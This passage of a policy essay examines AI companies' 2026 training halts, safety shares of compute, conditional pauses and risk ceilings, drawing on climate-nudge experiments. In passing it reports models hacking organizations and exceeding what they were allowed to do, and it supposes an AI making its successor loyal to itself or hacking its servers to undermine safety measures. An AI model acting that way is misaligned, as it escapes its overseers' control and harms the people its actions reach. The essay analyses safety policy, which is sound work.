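OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. OpenAI hasn't said that a threshold in its framework led to the halt.

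Anthropic called its August halt after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs and finding that its models had hacked three organizations. No threshold in its policy required the company to stop, because the policy no longer included a general promise to pause.

The November delay at Anthropic is harder to classify. Amodei says the company had not yet met its new standard for alignment and security (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Like an if-then commitment, the delay involved a standard, a missing safeguard and a halt. But Anthropic set the standard and the delay together, and it alone decides when it has met the standard. Amodei also didn't attribute the delay to either of the situations in which the policy still requires one.

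The sacrifice was real but limited. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up with a halted United States, and six weeks is about a ninth of that. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, but not to smaller research projects. Anthropic may also recover some of the lost time, as in Gan's pauses, because it will probably have more compute in January than it had in November. But the company had listed its shares only eleven days earlier, when investors cared a lot about growth, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the launch delays "costly".

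thezvi had written in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would publicly admit that he had been wrong about it. Whether six weeks is extended enough is a matter of taste.

Amodei doesn't regard the delay as a step toward stopping. The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

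Anthropic also adopted a written rule that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to work on future models. Most earlier commitments had no written limit on internal use, but this wait is far shorter than the nine months in the AI Futures Project's version of the idea.

### Who moved to safety work

Anthropic's November delay came with the largest reported transfer of staff toward alignment and related work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first people to move came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that the larger group following them includes some senior technical leaders.

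These are the people whose absence should slow capability research, so the transfer is probably a real sacrifice for Anthropic. But the company hasn't said how many of them are working on alignment, and some of the work is ordinary computer security, though on an unusual scale. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is building restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

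Anthropic also reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. This took no one from capability research, and the new work isn't alignment research. Better security lowers the chance that someone steals a dangerous model, and better reliability keeps the service running for customers, but neither does much to reveal whether a model has aims of its own. In Gan's formula, these engineers add little to safety knowledge, though a company could easily count them in its safety share.

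Neither company has reported its safety share of labor before and after such a move. Calculating that share requires the total number of researchers as well as the number who changed teams. Anthropic also hasn't said how much compute moved with the staff.

### What so few cases can show

There is one prominent pledge of a safety share and one prominent promise to pause, which the company later dropped. They came from different companies, so the kind of promise, the company or the timing could explain how each fared. The evidence therefore doesn't show which kind of promise is more likely to last.

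The two failures differed in how visible they were. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's shortfall only after people left and talked to a reporter, and they still have no figures. Anthropic had to publish a new version of its policy with a changelog, so anyone could see when the promise was removed. Its failure was visible because the promise was a clear rule in a public text, and a commitment to a safety share could be written the same way. If OpenAI had reported each year how many chip-hours its safety team used, outsiders would have seen the shortfall within twelve months.

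Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months and was never tested by a model that needed safeguards the company couldn't build in time. Anthropic dropped the promise as that situation came closer. OpenAI's equivalent rule has nearly been tested once, with Astra, and the company seems to have complied while giving up fairly little. No company is yet known to have halted for many months because a rule it wrote earlier required it.

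The 2026 halts show that leading companies can stop important work within days when they want to, even in a close race. They don't show that written triggers are unnecessary. Most of the halts followed embarrassing incidents that had already become public or soon would, and a fault that causes no visible incident wouldn't create the same pressure. Companies may also have continued work after private warnings, and those cases would not appear in the record.

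Some commitments can be checked on known dates. In an October 19 roadmap, Anthropic promised to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It plans to start pretraining its next model that same month, and outsiders will be able to see whether it publishes any evidence that it met its new standard before starting. OpenAI's original four-year period ends in July 2027.

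## Do the two work together, or does one displace the other?

A rising safety share and a conditional pause can work well together. In an illustrative schedule based on Gan's scenario, the rising share alone lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 55 percent, and a year-long halt halfway up the capability scale lowers it to 51 percent. Together they lower it to 35 percent. But adopting a rising safety share, the milder measure, could make a pause less likely. Experiments on climate policy have found that people support a strong measure less when a mild one is available. Those experiments didn't involve AI companies, though, and competition is a better explanation than displacement for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

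### Four ways to combine them

The table compares four designs that join some kind of limit on capability research with a shift of resources to safety.

| Design | What sets it off | What happens to capability research | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause with safety work | A date or a trigger | It stops, and its compute goes to safety | A fixed term, or finished safeguards |
| IFP's thresholds | Automated research that crosses a risk threshold | The riskiest work gives way to safety research or wider use of AI | Guidelines would have to settle this |
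| Adjusted shares | Measured capability | The government changes the minimum shares for customers and safety | Further measurements |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Estimated hazard at the ceiling | It slows just enough to stay there | Safety knowledge that lowers the hazard |

In a *pause with safety work*, agents and experiment budgets move together from capability research to safety. In the earlier example, all 1,000 of the developer's agents would work on safety with all 80 units of experiment compute. That is 8 units per 100 agents, compared with 1.6 when only the agents move.

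A larger safety share afterward can make up for a pause that is too short. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an immediate pause would have to last 17.2 months to keep every later model under a monthly hazard of 4.9 percent if safety research then returned to 5 percent of compute. That is five months more than the lead allows. By the same formulas, a 12-month pause is enough if the developer then keeps its safety share slightly above 25 percent. Because its compute has quadrupled, it can do this while giving customers a larger share than before.

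Under IFP's August 2026 proposal, a company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and talent to serving customers and building applications, or to research that makes further automation safer. This research includes work on the models and on society's resilience, such as better defenses against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would write the guidelines with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover if-then commitments, the human oversight that automated research requires, and how to divide resources between capability research and safety. They would also include plans for reassigning researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable.

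This commitment is fairly loose, since crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. IFP doesn't think automation justifies the move yet, and it isn't asking companies or the government to commit to particular guidelines. It sees the main value in planning ahead for explosive growth in capabilities. Its worry is almost the reverse of displacement, since it expects that without a prepared response, public alarm will produce badly designed measures, such as a ban on new data centers.

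In Gan's scenario, a year-long pause at the start leaves a risk of 40 percent if the compute freed from capability research goes to customers, but 15 percent if it goes to safety research. A company would probably choose customers, because they pay, so it would need an incentive to choose safety research. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and suggests that CAISI could subsidize compute for alignment teams. By mid-2026 Anthropic was spending about 66 times that amount on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, so subsidies on this scale could redirect only a small part of that spending.

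*Adjusted shares* are a version of the AI Futures Project's compute floors in which the government would measure AI capability and change the minimum shares for customers and safety in response. It could use a broad index of benchmark results, preferably including some private tests that are harder to game. Auditors would need to see results for models that companies use only internally.

In the pace equation, pace depends on the square root of research compute, so a government that wants to halve the pace has to cut capability research to a quarter, for example from 5 percent of compute to 1.25 percent. If AI makes research ten times as productive, keeping the pace steady requires cutting research compute to a hundredth. Regulators who keep adjusting the share this way will come close to a pause as capability rises, without making a separate decision to stop.

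Under a *monthly risk ceiling*, the developer may advance only as fast as the remaining room under the ceiling allows. In Gan's notation, with *c* for the ceiling, the fastest permitted pace is

pace = [*c* × e^*S* − *h*(*F*)] / *k*(*F*)

Suppose the ceiling is 5 percent a month and the model in use accounts for 3 percent. If advancing at full speed would add 4 percent, the developer may advance at half speed. If safety research then lowers all hazards by a fifth, the model accounts for 2.4 percent and full speed would add 3.2 percent, so the developer may advance at 81 percent of full speed. This gives it a reason to do more safety research. But if the model alone accounts for 6 percent, stopping development won't be enough to meet the ceiling, and the developer has to withdraw the model.

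A monthly ceiling still permits a lot of risk in total. A developer that stayed exactly at 4.9 percent monthly risk for 30 months would run a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. A limit on cumulative hazard would control this total more directly. Fixed safety shares determine how long development takes but not how risky it is, while a ceiling limits monthly risk but leaves the length of the delay uncertain.

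The AI Futures Project would use several of these designs in turn. It sees a pause as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume. Minimum safety shares could come next, followed by a risk ceiling once competent assessors exist.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below is an invented example with round numbers. The safety share is a share of compute, and the extra compute for safety comes from customers, who lose a little over 18 percent of their services during the takeoff period. Capability research keeps 50 percent of compute, so every capability arrives on its full-speed date unless a halt begins.

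| Capability level | Full-speed date | Safety share of compute | What the developer must show to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Automated Coder) | month 0 | 15% | Auditors can see how it uses its compute |
| 0.25 | month 11 | 20% | Its safety methods still work on its newest model |
| 0.5 | month 15 | 25% | Outside testers can't get the model past its monitoring |

Capability research stops if the developer reaches a level without meeting the goal, or at any time if someone finds something dangerous, for example that the AI is trying to make the next model loyal to itself. The compute for that research goes to safety, and the halt lasts until auditors agree that the developer has fixed the problem.

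These figures are rough estimates of each part's effect, based on Gan's formulas but not reported by Gan. They assume that the developer halts for 12 months, keeps the current model in use, and then follows the rest of its path a year late.

| | No halt | Halt at level 0.25 (month 11) | Halt at level 0.5 (month 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share stays at 5% | 75% | 28% | 51% |
| Safety share follows the schedule | 55% | 19% | 35% |

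If the tests miss a danger or the company refuses to stop, the halt fails, but the larger safety share still lowers the risk to 55 percent. If the company instead relabels capability research as safety work, a halt at level 0.5 still lowers the risk to 51 percent, provided the company does real safety research during it. Missed goals are useful triggers because they can start a halt early, whereas a dangerous finding may come only once the model is dangerous.

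A constant safety share of 20 percent would cost customers about the same as the stepped schedule and leave a risk of 51 percent without a halt, four points lower than under the schedule. The steps are worth the added risk only if linking them to the goals makes the goals easier to enforce.

The developer could also miss its goals because safety research doesn't work. The larger share then achieves nothing. A 12-month halt at level 0.5 raises the risk from 75 to 87 percent if the model stays in use, because people are exposed to a dangerous model for another year and learn nothing. If the developer instead withdraws the model and goes back to the Automated Coder, the total risk after a year of halt is about 31 percent, nearly all of it from before the halt. The halt therefore has to include withdrawal, and it shouldn't end on a fixed date.

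### How a share could take the place of a pause

Without a conditional pause, a developer that misses a scheduled safety goal reports the shortfall and carries on. It may still be spending a quarter of its compute on safety, and it can point to this when regulators or employees ask whether it should stop. But it can spend that much without having produced the missing safeguard. If safety problems turn out to be hard, the developer could be spending the most on safety when it has the strongest reason to stop.

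Displacement can happen even if nobody changes their mind about the danger. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a required safety share makes speed less dangerous, so the labs put more compute into capability research.

The AI Futures Project sees a similar danger in its preferred risk ceiling, and warns that a poor version could crowd out approaches that are harder to game.

One reader made the same kind of complaint about the AI Futures Project's larger plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The reader argued that regulating AI research while letting it continue hardly lowers the risk of extinction. The group replied that Plan S, a stricter option it had also included, was a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. A group can publish a milder plan without abandoning a stricter one, but people may hear less about the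 option it doesn't recommend.

### Was Anthropic's change a case of displacement?

Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause with dated goals and regular risk reports, so its policy now looks as it would if a commitment to safety research had displaced the pause. But Anthropic didn't offer to devote a share of its research labor to safety in exchange, and the large transfer of staff to safety work came nine months later.

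The parts of the promise that Anthropic kept are better evidence of its motives. It still commits to a delay if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a comparable model can show strong safeguards. A delay in those cases wouldn't let a careless rival get ahead, so competition better explains why Anthropic kept them. If it had come to see its goals and reports as a substitute for pausing, it would have had little reason to keep the promise in just those cases.

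The new goals may still have made the change easier to defend, both internally and in public. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Anthropic would have kept the old rule if it had lacked a replacement. The delay it announced in November shows that giving up the general promise didn't rule out stopping some work.

### Experiments on mild and strong policies

The best experimental evidence on displacement comes from climate policy. A *nudge* steers people toward a choice without forbidding the alternatives, for example by enrolling households in green electricity unless they opt out. In a 2017 blog post, the economist Richard Thaler, who helped popularize nudges, doubted that anyone treats them as substitutes for stronger policies. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein write in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* that this prompted them to test the question, and they published six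 experiments in 2019.

In the first study, 201 people made a hypothetical decision about a carbon tax of $40 a ton. When the tax was the only option, 70 percent supported it. When they could also choose the green-electricity nudge, 55 percent supported the tax, although they were free to choose both.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 800 people. Support for the carbon tax fell from 72 to 63 percent, and from 46 to 38 percent when they described the tax as more painful. In another experiment it fell from 45 to 26 percent. A nudge for retirement saving, however, left support at 44 percent, so people gave up the tax only when the nudge addressed the same problem, not because they were reluctant to choose two policies at once.

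Support for the tax also depended on the order of the questions. It was 61 percent among people asked about the tax first, 43 percent among those who decided on the nudge first, and 45 percent among those who considered both together. Asking about the tax first didn't reduce support for the nudge. The pattern was the same for a retirement nudge and an expansion of Social Security.

The researchers also found the effect among people with policy expertise. They surveyed 641 alumni of a public policy school, over half of whom had held a job in which they influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax fell from 76 to 59 percent when the alumni decided on the nudge first.

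People seem to have overestimated the nudge's effect. In the first experiment, they rated it about as effective as the tax. In the last, 70 percent supported the tax when asked about it first, and 60 percent did when asked about the nudge first. Support for the tax was 72 percent when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, and 73 percent when they pointed out that revenue from the tax could lower other taxes. About 80 percent supported the nudge in every version. Ho concludes in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that governments can use nudges without undermining stronger policies if people have realistic expectations of them.

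The same team ran all six experiments. In four of the comparisons support dropped, but the drop was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The pooled effect for the environmental results was a modest 0.3 standard deviations, and its size varied between studies. Earlier work that the team cites also found that reminding people of their own energy saving lowered their support for government action on climate change.

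Participants in these experiments made hypothetical choices that they wouldn't have to carry out. Executives and officials make most of the decisions about AI, and they make them repeatedly and know more about the measures. They may be less likely to overestimate a safety share by mistake, but an executive who wants to avoid a pause has a reason to exaggerate the share's effect. The experiments are more informative about the public and lawmakers, whose support a binding pause would need.

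The comparison also depends on the size of the safety share. Giving up a carbon tax for a nudge is a bad trade because the nudge achieves much less. A safety share that customers pay for is similarly weaker than an early pause in Gan's scenario. But compute floors that cut capability research to 7.7 percent leave about as little risk as a year-long pause, so replacing the pause with them would do much less harm.

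### How much displacement would it take?

Even if a safety share made a halt less likely, it could still lower the overall risk. Suppose that without a larger safety share, a developer has an 80 percent chance of halting at level 0.25. With the risks from the illustrative schedule, the expected risk is 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 75, or about 37 percent. Adopting the schedule raises the overall risk only if it cuts the chance of a halt below 49 percent, a fall of about two fifths, which is roughly as large as the biggest drop in support in the climate experiments.

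If a halt was initially 50 percent likely, raising the safety share would do harm only if it cut that chance to below 10 percent. For a halt at level 0.5, raising the share is the better choice even if it removes any chance of a halt, unless the halt was more than 83 percent likely.

Displacing conditional pauses does the most harm if companies would really have paused, and paused early. People who doubt that any company would keep a promise to pause have less reason to worry about displacement. But this reasoning assumes that safety research works. If it doesn't, raising its share of research labor achieves nothing, and any fall in the chance of a pause is a pure loss.

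### Does an early measure make a later pause easier?

Pausing now could also give up the chance to pause later, when it would matter more. Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, raised this worry in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, especially about voluntary pauses. He argued that willingness to pause does much more good later, when an AI might be able to hack the servers it runs on and undermine the safety measures around it. Clear evidence of such abilities would also create more political momentum for a pause.

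This was partly why he didn't sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He said he might see a binding agreement among the great powers differently. He also supported rules that require companies to report on powerful new models, because they let governments step in later without slowing progress much now. A modest safety share that customers pay for has the same advantage, since it doesn't use up any of the lead.

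Shulman's argument depends on willingness to pause being limited. People who favor an early pause reply that it would make later ones easier, because governments would already have the institutions and the public would be used to the idea. The events of 2026 slightly support this reply. OpenAI halted some training in August and much more in September, and Anthropic stopped some of its work in August and again in November. Neither company's first halt seems to have used up its willingness to pause, though new incidents helped cause OpenAI's second one. All of these halts were probably too short to test the argument properly.

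Asking for a pause too early could also produce a poor version of one. *We're Not Ready*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that advocating for a pause now might lead to a "partial pause", such as one that is mandatory in some countries but not others.

The AI Futures Project expects early limits to help by setting a precedent and teaching governments and companies how to pace development competently. It also warns that those who wait for the Automated Coder may never act, because the government could change its mind or more dangerous milestones could pass before people agree that the Automated Coder has arrived. It therefore wants to try out the safety floor and its other proposals soon, so that an effective version of each is ready at short notice.

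A trial like this would build much of what a halt requires. Auditors who check a safety share learn to read a company's compute records and distinguish its workloads, and they already have access to its systems when a halt begins. The AI Futures Project also suggests testing only the checks, for example by verifying how much compute serves outside customers without setting a minimum. This would train auditors without giving a company a measure it could present as a substitute for a pause. IFP's plans for a verification consortium and a fully verifiable data center have the same advantage.

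### Guarding against displacement

Legislators or a company's board could decide on the halt before the safety share. In the climate experiments, people who decided on the tax first still supported the nudge, but support for the tax was lower when the nudge came first. Offering the two together didn't help, because people could choose the nudge alone. A single rule containing both the halt and the safety share would prevent that kind of choice, particularly if removing the halt also removed whatever the company gets in return, such as permission to keep training.

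The rule should also specify what the share achieves without a halt. In the illustrative schedule, that would mean publishing the 55 percent figure next to the 35 percent figure, with the uncertainty in both. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support for climate policies* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting mild measures as steps toward a larger goal. For a safety share, that goal could be a specific safeguard that the developer must finish before continuing.

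Spending on safety research shouldn't count as a safeguard, because a developer might use its whole safety share without learning how to monitor its newest model. The conditions for a halt should depend on test results and incidents instead. The decision to halt is also less open to pressure if work stops by default when a goal is overdue and someone outside the company decides when it may resume. If a rule requires proof of danger before work stops, a company can gain time by disputing the evidence.

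Companies will sometimes have good reasons to change their commitments. A waiting period of several months between announcing a weaker rule and applying it would give employees and regulators time to respond. It would also make it harder for a company to drop a promise to pause just before it would have to pause.

None of these features removes the pressure from rivals that seems to have ended Anthropic's general promise. A company can write the halt first, describe the safety share honestly and still abandon the halt when a competitor is about to overtake it. Preventing that would require the same halt to bind its competitors too.
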